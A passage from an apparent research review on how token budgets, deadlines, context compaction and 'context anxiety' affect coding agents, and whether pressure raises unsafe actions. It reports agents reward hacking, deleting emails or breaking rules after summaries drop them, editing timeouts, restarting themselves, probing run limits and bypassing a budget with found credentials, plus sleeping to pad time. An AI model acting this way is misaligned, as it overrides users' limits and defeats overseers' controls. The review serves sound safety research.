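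Reading an agent's reasoning for signs of stress would not reliably reveal the influence of the "desperate" vector. Increasing this vector raised cheating as much as reducing the "calm" vector did, but the written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

### Why this does not show that budget warnings cause cheating

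The steering experiments establish that the vector can raise reward hacking in Sonnet 4.5, and running low on tokens activates the same vector. These findings don't establish that a message about low tokens increases cheating, because there is no evidence that such a message activates the vector strongly enough, and for long enough, to change what the agent does.

The only evidence linking tokens to the vector is a single transcript, which Anthropic presents as an illustration. There is no matching session in which the model did the same work without a counter. Other things late in a coding session, such as a long list of unfinished tasks, might also activate the vector.

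The time limit in the summing task set how fast Claude's function had to run, not how long Claude could work. The task therefore doesn't show how a limit on working time affects Claude. The vector rose after each failure, which suggests that repeated failure caused the rise. The internal signal that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found behaved the same way.

Another problem is that researchers choose how much of the vector to add in a steering experiment, and a counter might produce only a small fraction of that amount. The 70% figure doesn't show what effect a small amount would have. The activity may also be brief. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current or next piece of text rather than a lasting state. A model can look back at earlier parts of the conversation, so a brief activation could still affect a later decision, but this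 would need its own test.

Besides activating a vector, a budget message gives the agent information it can use to plan, and it may lead the agent to report partial work instead of being cut off. Even if the message made the agent somewhat more inclined to cheat, these effects could cancel that out.

One of the researchers' checks could be adapted to find out. In it, a user mentions taking a dose of a painkiller, and the researchers change only the size of the dose. The "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose becomes more dangerous. A similar test could keep a coding transcript fixed and change only the number of tokens remaining. If the "desperate" vector becomes more active as the number falls, the next step would be to run impossible coding tasks with and without the counter and compare the rates of reward hacking. If the vector is responsible for any difference, suppressing it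 in both groups should shrink or eliminate that difference.

### A small experiment on the same model

*Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, a blog post by wonderingaboutai, tests the effect on behaviour directly but on a small scale, using 250 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five tasks were fixing three bugs, renaming functions across 13 files, answering questions from documents, planning and writing a function, and writing three functions from a description. The model attempted each task five or ten times under each of seven conditions.

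In the control condition, the model could write up to 8,000 tokens, and the instructions did not mention a limit. All of its answers were correct. Another condition imposed a hidden cap of 250 tokens per reply. The model did not write shorter answers, so the cap cut off 82% of its replies. Only 56% of the replies counted as correct.

In a third condition, the blogger told the model in its instructions that about 500 tokens remained for the response and asked it to be efficient. Nothing enforced this budget. By the blogger's measure, all 50 answers were correct, as in the control condition. The model did respond to the announcement, however. In the task that asked for a plan followed by code, the plan was about 35% shorter relative to the code.

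The blogger had expected the opposite, based on Anthropic's study. The result fits the Budget Tracker results, in which agents that were told their limits also did better. The blogger argues that a model can choose a shorter answer from the start if the limit is announced, whereas a hidden limit cuts it off with no chance to adapt.

The blogger also describes the failures under the hidden cap as a sign of the internal "desperation" that Anthropic found. But the model had no information about the cap, so it could not have been reacting to it. A reply that breaks off after 250 tokens was truncated, and the same would happen to a calm model.

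The experiment has several limits, most of which the blogger acknowledges. One person ran it on one model, using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to help write the code and score the results. A program scored the answers by searching for required patterns, so a reply that broke off could still pass if those patterns appeared before the break. The plan result comes from only ten runs in the announced condition and five in the control. The perfect score is also less precise than it looks, because a model that fails 6% of the time would still complete 50 runs without a failure about one time in twenty.

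The tasks also offered little reason to cheat, since the model could solve all of them honestly and always did in the control condition. Anthropic's steering experiments used tasks that had no honest solution. An announced budget might be harmless on solvable tasks and still make cheating more likely on tasks with no honest solution. The announcement also included advice to be efficient, as the Budget Tracker's does. The model gave a single reply without using tools, unlike an agent that watches a counter fall over 50 steps.

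The other four conditions loosened the output limit or did not test one. A hidden cap of 800 tokens caused fewer failures than the cap of 250. Adding about 150,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the task did not reduce correctness. In the remaining two conditions, the task came after 15 or 25 exchanges about coding.

These exchanges did not affect four of the five tasks, but success at writing functions from a description fell to 10% after 15 exchanges and to zero after 25. The model often described test cases in prose instead of writing them as runnable code, without mentioning the change. The blogger had written the exchanges in advance, and the model may have picked up their question-and-answer style. Nobody had told the model that space was short, and the 150,000 tokens of filler had used far more of the window than the exchanges did without causing any failures.

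## Context limits and the belief that space is running out

An agent that works for long enough fills its context window, even if the tester has set no cap on steps or tokens. If it expects to run out of space, it may hurry and break a rule. It may also break a rule because the harness replaced its history with a summary that left the rule out. The two breaches can look the same, but only the first results from pressure.

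### What happens as the window fills

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. Suppose an OpenCode agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 4,000 in each tool cycle. After 38 cycles the conversation passes 160,000 tokens, one of the thresholds the researchers set. OpenCode then compacts the conversation. It asks the model to summarise its work, then starts a new conversation containing only the system message, the summary and an instruction to continue. The agent carries on, and the window begins to fill again. With this threshold, the GPT models in the study averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

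Files the agent has written stay on disk, so it can read them again. The user's first message disappears, along with any rules in it that the summary doesn't repeat. Some harnesses keep more of the original text. NVIDIA's NOOA, the harness used in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), by default keeps the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word and summarises everything in between.

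A harness can also clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic calls this a context reset.

### Cognition's account of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025 the AI company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published its observations, which Nolan (2025) summarised for Fortune in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. As the model approached its context limit, it began summarising its work unprompted and making quicker decisions to finish. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it believed that space was running out, even though plenty remained. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

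The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and it gave its estimates as very precise figures. This is odd, since Anthropic's servers can send this model a running count. Nolan's article gives no explanation.

Cognition responded by enabling a version of the model with a one-million-token window, then in beta, but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. According to Cognition, the model then behaved normally and stopped taking the shortcuts.

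This remedy separates the limit the model believes in from the real one. With the ordinary window, an agent that has used 180,000 tokens has 20,000 left and may take shortcuts. Under Cognition's arrangement, it still has 20,000 left before the cap but believes it has about 820,000. The length of the history and the remaining space are the same in both cases, so if the shortcuts disappear, the explanation left is the agent's belief that it was running out of space.

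That reasoning holds only if nothing else changed, and Cognition did not run a controlled study. It announced the new Devin after testing the model "over the past few days", while it was also rebuilding the agent. The long-context version may also have differed from the ordinary one in other ways. A controlled test would cap every agent at 200,000 tokens, choose at random which agents get the larger window, and count the shortcuts in each group.

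Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar case, in which Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it sensed its context limit approaching, and gives this as an example of a weakness that harness designers should recheck as models improve. Compaction did not solve the problem, so Anthropic added context resets. Since compaction frees space, an agent that only compared its remaining work with its remaining tokens should have stopped finishing early afterwards. Because the behavior continued, it looks more like a habit from training. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, a thread posted on 29 September, guessed that Anthropic had trained the working style of its own coding agent into the model, but neither Anthropic's observation nor Kellogg's establishes this.

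### Measuring context anxiety with a puzzle

In *Lost in Context*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure context anxiety systematically. They define it as a model's worry that it cannot finish within its token limits when it has enough tokens to do so.

Their main task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 2 disks need 3 moves and 12 disks need 4,095. The models had to list every move in a single reply. The researchers gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks, leaving out 9 and 11, and analysed 1,585 answers. The instructions did not mention a token limit.

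The researchers had other language models search the reasoning for signs of context anxiety, meaning remarks that the full answer would be too long to write out. They classed a failure as anxiety-driven if the model abandoned the puzzle while claiming it lacked the resources, and as capability-driven if it tried and got the answer wrong. The table also lists each model's output cap and the length of a 12-disk answer, based on the paper's estimates of 25 tokens per move for Claude models and 13 for the others.

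| Model | Anxiety-driven share of failures | Output cap (tokens) | 12-disk answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | about 53,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | about 53,000 |

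The researchers also asked each model to estimate how many tokens its answer had taken, then divided the estimate by the true number, after limiting extreme values. Models overestimated by about 24% when their reasoning contained a worried remark and underestimated by 19% when it did not.

With the model and the number of disks held constant, answers with such a remark were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct. When they were correct, they used about 2,300 (54%) more tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models overestimate how many tokens a puzzle will take, so they give up on puzzles they could solve.

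The evidence for that chain of causes is weak. The researchers collected the estimates after the model had answered, by showing it its finished solution and asking it to count the tokens. This measures how well a model counts tokens in existing text, but the theory is about what the model expected before it gave up. The ratio may also be distorted, because a model that gives up leaves a short answer, so even a modest guess can be too high.

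The link with accuracy is a correlation. Losing track of the disks may cause a model both to remark on the length of the answer and to get it wrong. The link also partly follows from the definitions, since a model that abandons a puzzle cannot solve it.

The belief that space was running out may sometimes have been correct. At the paper's estimate of 25 tokens per move, a 12-disk answer exceeds both Claude models' output caps, although the researchers state that every puzzle fits. The paper also reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, so the estimate may be too high. For DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a full 12-disk answer would leave only about 7,000 tokens for reasoning, if reasoning counts towards the cap.

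The detector is also imprecise. On 50 samples labelled by three people, it missed 20% of the cases they had identified and flagged 21% of the others. The labellers agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

A second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, avoids the problem with the caps because even the largest grids needed at most about 7,000 tokens of output. Answers with a worried remark were again less accurate. But the correct ones were shorter than correct answers without such a remark, so the 54% increase does not generalise.

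The researchers also trained a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on reasoning that led to correct answers and contained no worried remarks. They trained it on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. With 5 disks, the share of answers with a worried remark fell from 28% to 12% and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. With 7 disks, the share fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. A model trained on all correct reasoning, including worried examples, reached 46.7% accuracy with 5 disks, which suggests that the filtering mattered. The drop in remarks is less informative, because training on text without them teaches a model not to write them, even if the underlying expectation hasn't changed.

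The study's main limitation as evidence about harm rates is that all the failures it classed as anxiety-driven were cases of giving up. Giving up is the cautious response to scarcity, and the puzzle offered no forbidden shortcut. The study also concerns the length of a single reply, while Cognition described long sessions with tools. That difference may explain why Sonnet 4.5, the model that worried Cognition, had one of the lowest shares of anxiety-driven failures.

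### When models decide for themselves when to compact

Devoto and colleagues tested four newer models that could compact their own history. The models saw a live indicator of how full their context was, and the standard instructions were to consider compacting only once it was 85% full. The researchers then removed that instruction and measured how full the context was when each model first compacted.

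Kimi K3's median first compaction fell from about 84% to 29% of a 128,000-token budget, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 83% to 40% of a 256,000-token budget. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted when it had the instruction, but compacted regularly without it, at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

Devoto and colleagues also call this context anxiety, but a model that can see that 70% of its space is free could compact early without falsely believing that it is running out. They note that Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs in training, which may have taught it to save tokens regardless of how many are left. Early compaction lowered the scores of Kimi and DeepSeek. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, both scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the harness handled compaction. GPT and Opus showed no comparable change.

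When warned that the context was nearly full, Opus with a budget of 64,000 tokens usually gave its final answer, while the other models mostly compacted their context and continued. Opus's behavior resembles the early wrap-up in Sonnet 4.5, although the study does not establish how many of its answers were premature.

### Facts lost in compaction

After compaction, all an agent knows about its earlier work is what the summary contains and what it can look up again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had each of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then resumed the task with the summary.

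The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% when the best model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the summaries. Some of the failures occurred because the agent was cut off. It was allowed only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so it could run out before finishing if it had to repeat a search.

Other failures came from summaries that presented a tentative finding as settled. This error appeared in 56.7% of the runs that failed early and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. An agent that submits an unchecked answer after reading such a summary looks rushed, but it may be treating the answer as already checked.

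### Rules lost in compaction

The CompAct-Bench harness carries the task and the system message over word for word, so its summaries can lose facts but not the original instructions. Other studies tested what happens when a summary can also lose the rules.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed up a Meta employee's report that an AI assistant had deleted her emails. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. The user then sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived.

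Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested cause and effect more directly. Agents were given rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later received an ordinary request that would break one, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Seven models never broke a rule while the full history was visible, but they broke one in 30% of episodes after compaction replaced it with a summary. Chen then edited the summaries for one model, GLM-5.1, which broke the rules in 60% of episodes when the summary left them out and in none when Chen put them back into the same summary.

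The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from summaries by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rule's position also matters, since compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user.

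Estimates of how often compaction loses instructions vary widely. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of instructions on average, while Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions. The tests differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues placed one instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of often unrelated text, while many instructions in the real sessions described the product the user wanted. In those sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the product requirements, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone, the two groups that include most safety rules.

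Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each summary draws on the one before. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. An agent that compacts early because it believes space is running out will usually compact more often, which could cause it to lose more rules.

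### Separating forgetting from pressure

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied urgency and missing rules independently. Five models worked on simulated office and technical tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or releasing software. Some instructions added urgency, for example an imminent release or tight storage limits, and some histories had a summary that deliberately left out the rules. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did something unauthorised, counting only runs where it had the opportunity. The first row's percentages are calculated from the paper's totals.

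| | No added urgency | Added urgency |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules visible** | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| **Rules missing** | 49.3% | 60.7% |

Each cell covers 150 runs. Urgency added only two violations when the rules were visible, which could easily be chance. It added 17 when the rules were missing, though one of the five models became slightly safer. The missing rules had a much larger effect than urgency in either column. None of the urgent messages were about the agent's context window, so the experiment does not measure the effect of believing that space is running out.

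In another comparison, Ying and colleagues found violations in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the rules and in none when it kept them. They chose four tasks with high violation rates and removed the rules on purpose, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often ordinary compaction leads to harm.

Forgetting does not explain every late violation either. In Salle and colleagues' runs, reward hacking began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the agent's context. They suggest that cheating might instead lead to the rule being left out of the summary, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to repeat it.

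A tester who finds more violations late in long episodes can start by reading the summaries to see whether the rule survived, then have the harness insert the rule word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven of Chen's models and added about 47 tokens each time. Restating the rule was less effective in the inbox test, where the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so a tester should check the summary's description of the task too. With the rule and the task intact, the tester can vary the size of the context window the agent believes it has, as Cognition did. Any remaining difference in violations would be evidence of pressure.

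## Wall-clock timeouts and an agent's poor sense of time

An agent can count its steps by looking back through the conversation, but it does not perceive time passing and can determine how long it has worked only from a tool, a timestamp or a message. Under a time limit, it may therefore overrun a deadline without noticing, or hurry to meet one that is hours away.

### Estimating time without a clock

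*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model that knew its generation speed could convert the tokens it had written into seconds. But that speed varies. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) recorded Claude Fable 5.1 writing about 80 tokens per second, so a 6,000-token reply would take about 75 seconds. On a server half as fast, the same reply would take two and a half minutes, and nothing in the text would show the difference. The method also misses the time an agent spends waiting for a command to finish.

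Speed also determines how many steps fit into a time limit. Suppose that in each step the model writes for 20 seconds and a command runs for 10. An hour then allows 120 steps. If the model's server slows to half its speed, each step takes 50 seconds and the hour allows only 72. A cap of 100 steps would allow the same number at either speed.

Models have tended to overestimate how long their own tasks will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), models from four families overestimated by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Newer models do better but still usually overestimate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents to forecast how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then ran the tasks without a limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high for 83% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Fable 5.1's for 63%.

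Estimating a run's length afterwards is easier, as long as the transcript contains timestamps or other clues about time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. With the time clues removed, the factor rose to 5.38. Most of that error came from short question-answering runs, and the factor was 1.7 without them.

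An agent that overestimates how long honest work takes may give up on it too soon. If it has ten minutes left and expects a six-minute repair to take eighteen, a workaround looks like the only way to pass. But when Lin and colleagues questioned models partway through a task, the models mostly underestimated how much budget they still needed. Which error matters more may depend on when the agent makes its estimate.

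Access to a clock helps only if the agent checks it early enough. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, timed itself from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. A five-minute timeout would have ended the episode before the agent checked the clock at all.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* tests agents under both clocks and turn limits. Two copies of a GPT-5.1 chat model had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer, and each message used up time at the pace of human speech. When the agents learned the total time only at the start, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When they also saw the remaining seconds at every turn, they reached a deal in 97 of 300. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, they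 succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. The researchers treat the turn limit as a diagnostic rather than a matched comparison, but the result shows that the agents could negotiate well enough when they did not have to track time.

A reminder to "act with urgency", with no number in it, produced even more deals than the countdown. So the agents struggled partly because they lacked the remaining time and partly because they did not reliably use it to decide to settle. Instructing the agents to estimate the remaining time raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. The experiment does not show whether urgent wording also encourages workarounds, because accepting a decent offer before the deadline is a sensible response and the negotiation offered no forbidden shortcut.

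### Slow and fast agents under the same limit

A time limit can cut off a capable but slow agent. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents run out of time on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, each with its own time limit. In the repaired version of the benchmark, more than half of all failed trials ended in a timeout. The share was 68% for agents in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 18% for those in Google's Gemini CLI. The two harnesses ran different models, so the harnesses may not have caused the gap.

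The researchers then extended the limits to as much as 32 times the original, which turns 15 minutes into eight hours. They ran OpenAI models in Codex, the company's own harness, and in Terminus-2, the benchmark's basic one. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in Codex. With the longest limits, most of that gap disappeared according to the paper's results section, though the abstract describes it as closed. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

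Under the standard limits, a tester could have concluded that Terminus-2 makes GPT-5.4 much less capable, when it mainly makes the model slower. At the largest limits, few runs timed out except among some small models, so most of the remaining failures had other causes. Buchanan and colleagues measured success, not unsafe behaviour, and their result can be explained without pressure, because slow agents could finish when they had more time.

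The result also depends on what the harness does with unfinished work. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has left behind, and 11.8% of timed-out trials pass. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) has a stricter rule. Its agents build prediction models from tables of data, under hard limits of 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds. A run that exceeds its limit by more than a small grace period counts as a timeout and fails, even if the agent has already saved a valid submission.

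This rule rewards an agent for stopping early, but only if the agent can tell how much time has passed. Pinchuk found that average performance improved with larger budgets. However, the instructions also changed with the budget, and those for 1,200 seconds focused on a particular machine learning method, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to the extra time. The reported score is the median of the first five successful runs, so timeouts lower an agent's success rate but not its score.

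Evaluators can also apply the time limit after the run. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find faults in code, lets each agent run once and then counts only the runs that finished within 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes of active generation. The agents never worked under these shorter deadlines, so the deadlines cannot have changed their behaviour. This method isolates the effect of a cut-off, but it does not show what an agent would do if it knew about a 10-minute limit from the start.

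The model's settings and the company that serves it can matter as much as the harness. In the negotiation study, when agents knew only the total time, the small model Qwen3-8B closed 31% of deals with reasoning off and none with reasoning on. It wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message, which used up the time after a few turns. When the researchers returned to this model months later, the original provider no longer offered it, and a replacement setup did not reproduce the earlier results. They dropped those runs but did not attribute the difference specifically to the provider, because other details may also have changed.

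Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested the effect of the route to the model more directly by repeating some runs through an intermediary, OpenRouter, with everything else unchanged. Astra finished on time in 7 of 20 runs through OpenRouter, compared with 12 of the same 20 when connected directly. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to keep the provider fixed when comparing agents under a time limit.

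### Agents that leave time unused

In several long tests, agents rushed even when they had plenty of time. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days and $3,000 worth of tokens to write a research paper. Both left more than half their token budget unspent, and one stopped seven hours early, although they could check a clock and were encouraged to use what remained. Much of the rushing happened at the beginning. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five.

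The researchers suspect that the agents misjudged what they could do in the time. An agent learns from human writing, in which revising a paper takes days, but it can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The logs contained no significant reward hacking, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This is reassuring about long deadlines but provides little evidence about short ones, because these agents were not running out of time.

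The same study cites a similar case from PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model. According to a note on the leaderboard, GPT-5.5 was "manually prompted to continue each time it stopped" before the time was up, so its result depended partly on human intervention.

Agents do not always stop early. The researchers repeated one of the two research projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a harness that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget left. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining, and only a few hundred dollars of that was left for writing the paper. An agent with several limits can therefore run short of one resource while it has far more than it needs of another, and tracking time alone would not have revealed the shortage here.

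*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that misjudged time and then recovered honestly. Claude Opus 4.5 checked a timer script, which showed almost ten hours remaining, and started a training job on about 203,000 examples. The command timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of the work done and an estimated nine hours to go. The agent checked the timer again, found that 3 hours and 57 minutes remained, and cut the training data to 20,000 examples, which allowed the job to finish. With 48 minutes left, the agent ran one more round of training, which raised the score of the model it was training from 28.7% to 37.3%.

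*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a stated time limit changes behaviour. Its 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, have no pass mark, so the agent has to decide when to stop. The researchers kept the task and tools fixed and told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four hours or eight. With the longer limit, it scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours (38 and 40 of 48), and no run reached its limit. Truncation therefore cannot explain the difference, which leaves the stated limit as the explanation.

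Opus did not rush to finish within the shorter limit, though. On the aircraft task, it often stopped after about an hour, with three hours left. It seems to have treated the deadline as a hint about how much work to put into the task.

Other models responded differently. With limits from 1/128 of the full time up to the full time, Claude Fable 5.2 used 82% to 88% of its allotted time and Opus used 60% to 75%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used nearly all of theirs, partly by running commands in the background while they continued to work. GLM-5.3 spent the same amount of time on the aircraft task whether its stated limit was eight or sixteen hours. Halving a limit may therefore pressure some models more than others, and may not pressure some at all.

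Cole and colleagues also checked for attempts to gain score without doing the intended engineering and found them in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%). All the trials ran at the full limit, so the figure does not show whether tight limits make such attempts more common.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) includes preliminary runs of PostTrainBench with less training time, in which agents cheated in four of five cases. Each case was a single run, and both the model the agent had to train and the computing budget varied between runs. The paper also calls these agents "unconstrained", so they may have differed in more than the time they were given. The results are a reason to test properly whether tight deadlines increase cheating, but they cannot establish that the deadline caused the cheating in these runs.

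### When the limit becomes the target

A time limit sets a maximum, but an agent may treat it as an amount of time to fill. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko explicitly asked agents to fill the time, adding an instruction to work on the task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, and the requested time typically increased fourfold from one attempt to the next.

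| Agent | Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when the request grew 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1-fold |

Astra kept time best, but it did not always use the time for work. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of its on-time runs on agent tasks. In 11, the agent was still making progress near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command to wait until the time was up. On one science question, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds but kept checking the clock until the requested 75 seconds had passed.

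The extra time usually did not improve the result. The score was the same with the longest request as with the shortest for nearly two thirds of the tasks, and higher for about a quarter.

Fable's weak response in AgentTime seems to conflict with OWE-Bench, where a newer version of Fable used a nearly constant share of every limit. The kind of task probably explains much of the difference. All the tasks in OWE-Bench are open-ended, while many in AgentTime have a natural end, such as a question with one correct answer. On those, Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It followed the request much more closely on open-ended work. For example, on one programming contest task, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes produced runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

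An agent that sleeps is arguably obeying a literal instruction to work for a full hour, so these runs do not show that agents pad their time under an ordinary limit. The GPT models in OWE-Bench used almost all of their limits without being asked to, and each doubling of the time still added about 5 points to their scores, which suggests that much of the time went into real work. Sleeping becomes dishonest if the agent then reports an hour of effort. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko leave testing whether agents tell the user that they finished early or waited to later work, and they caution that sleeping alone is not evidence of evading oversight.

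### Agents that change or investigate their time limits

An agent that is short of time can also try to get more of it. The best-known case is the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI presented in August 2024 that used language models to run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. When its experiments hit the timeout in one run, the system tried to edit its code to extend the timeout instead of making the code faster. In another run, it edited a script so that it kept restarting itself. Sakana AI listed both under "bloopers" and recommended isolating the system from the rest of the computer.

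Judging by the code the company released, the system was instructed to edit an experiment script, and the timeout it changed appears to have been inside that script. The released instructions neither mention the timeout nor forbid changing it. The edit was still a workaround in the sense used here, because the designers did not intend it, but there is no sign that the system knowingly broke a rule.

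Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a September 2026 investigation by Von Arx and colleagues into agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. The agents reportedly used an external "heartbeat", a regular signal, to probe when their runs would end, and shared information between runs on public wikis. If agents can measure when earlier runs stopped and pass the result on, a later agent may know about a limit that its own harness never announced.

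Testers who look for such behaviour have to distinguish between a command's timeout and the episode's time limit. An agent whose training job stops after an hour may reasonably restart it with a longer timeout, as long as the whole job still fits within the episode. This does not justify extending the episode itself, which the harness can prevent by keeping the timer out of the agent's reach. In AgentTime, the timer ran outside the agent's container, so the agent could read the time but could not change the recorded duration.

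## Whether deadlines and scarcity raise the rate of unsafe actions

Cole and colleagues found that a stated deadline can change how long Claude Opus 5.5 works. An experiment would have to count unsafe actions to find out whether a deadline also makes an agent more likely to break a rule.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks under different harness limits and compare the rates of unsafe actions. Each task would offer an honest route and a forbidden shortcut. In a random half of the runs, the tester would tell the agent that it has 20 steps, and in the other half that it has 200. The tester would then compare how many runs in each group include the shortcut within the first 20 steps. The comparison must exclude later steps because an agent that works for 200 steps has more chances to do something unsafe. Rerunning a benchmark with a larger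 step or token cap changes both how much room the agent expects to have and how many chances it gets to act unsafely.

The test would also have to be fairly large. If 10% of agents take the shortcut when they expect 200 steps and 15% do when they expect 20, the tester needs about 700 episodes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

We know of no published experiment that tests whether deadlines or scarcity raise the rate of unsafe actions, although one may exist. *ToolBottleneckBench* comes close. It measures how well agents use tools under fixed harness limits, and it allows only two more tool calls than the task is known to need. But it measures task performance rather than unsafe actions, and its harness stops an episode as soon as the agent can no longer succeed within the call limit. This removes the part of the episode in which an agent would have the strongest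 reason to cheat.

*RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which agents carry out AI research, describes a single run in which Claude Opus 5 got around its budget. The agent found the credentials for its own model in its container and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after each request, and the unchanged balance confirmed that the requests bypassed the budget. It had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, when the researchers stopped the run. The agent began bypassing the budget shortly after the run started, so a nearly exhausted budget is an unlikely explanation. With one run and no comparison group, the case cannot show whether a larger budget would have prevented the behaviour.

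The other evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments that pressured agents with messages and threats, or with tasks they had little chance of completing honestly.

### A safe tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these experiments. It has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, such as an AI system copying itself. In each scenario, the agent has a job, a task and two simulated tools that could complete the task. One tool is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and describe the damage it would do.

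The safe tool always returns an error explaining that the fault is in the backend system, not the agent's request. The agent has up to 12 turns before it receives a message pressing it to finish. It receives up to 12 such messages, each more intense than the last and followed by up to 12 more turns, so an episode can last 156 turns. The agent can declare that it is giving up, but this only brings the next message sooner. The episode ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or the last round is over.

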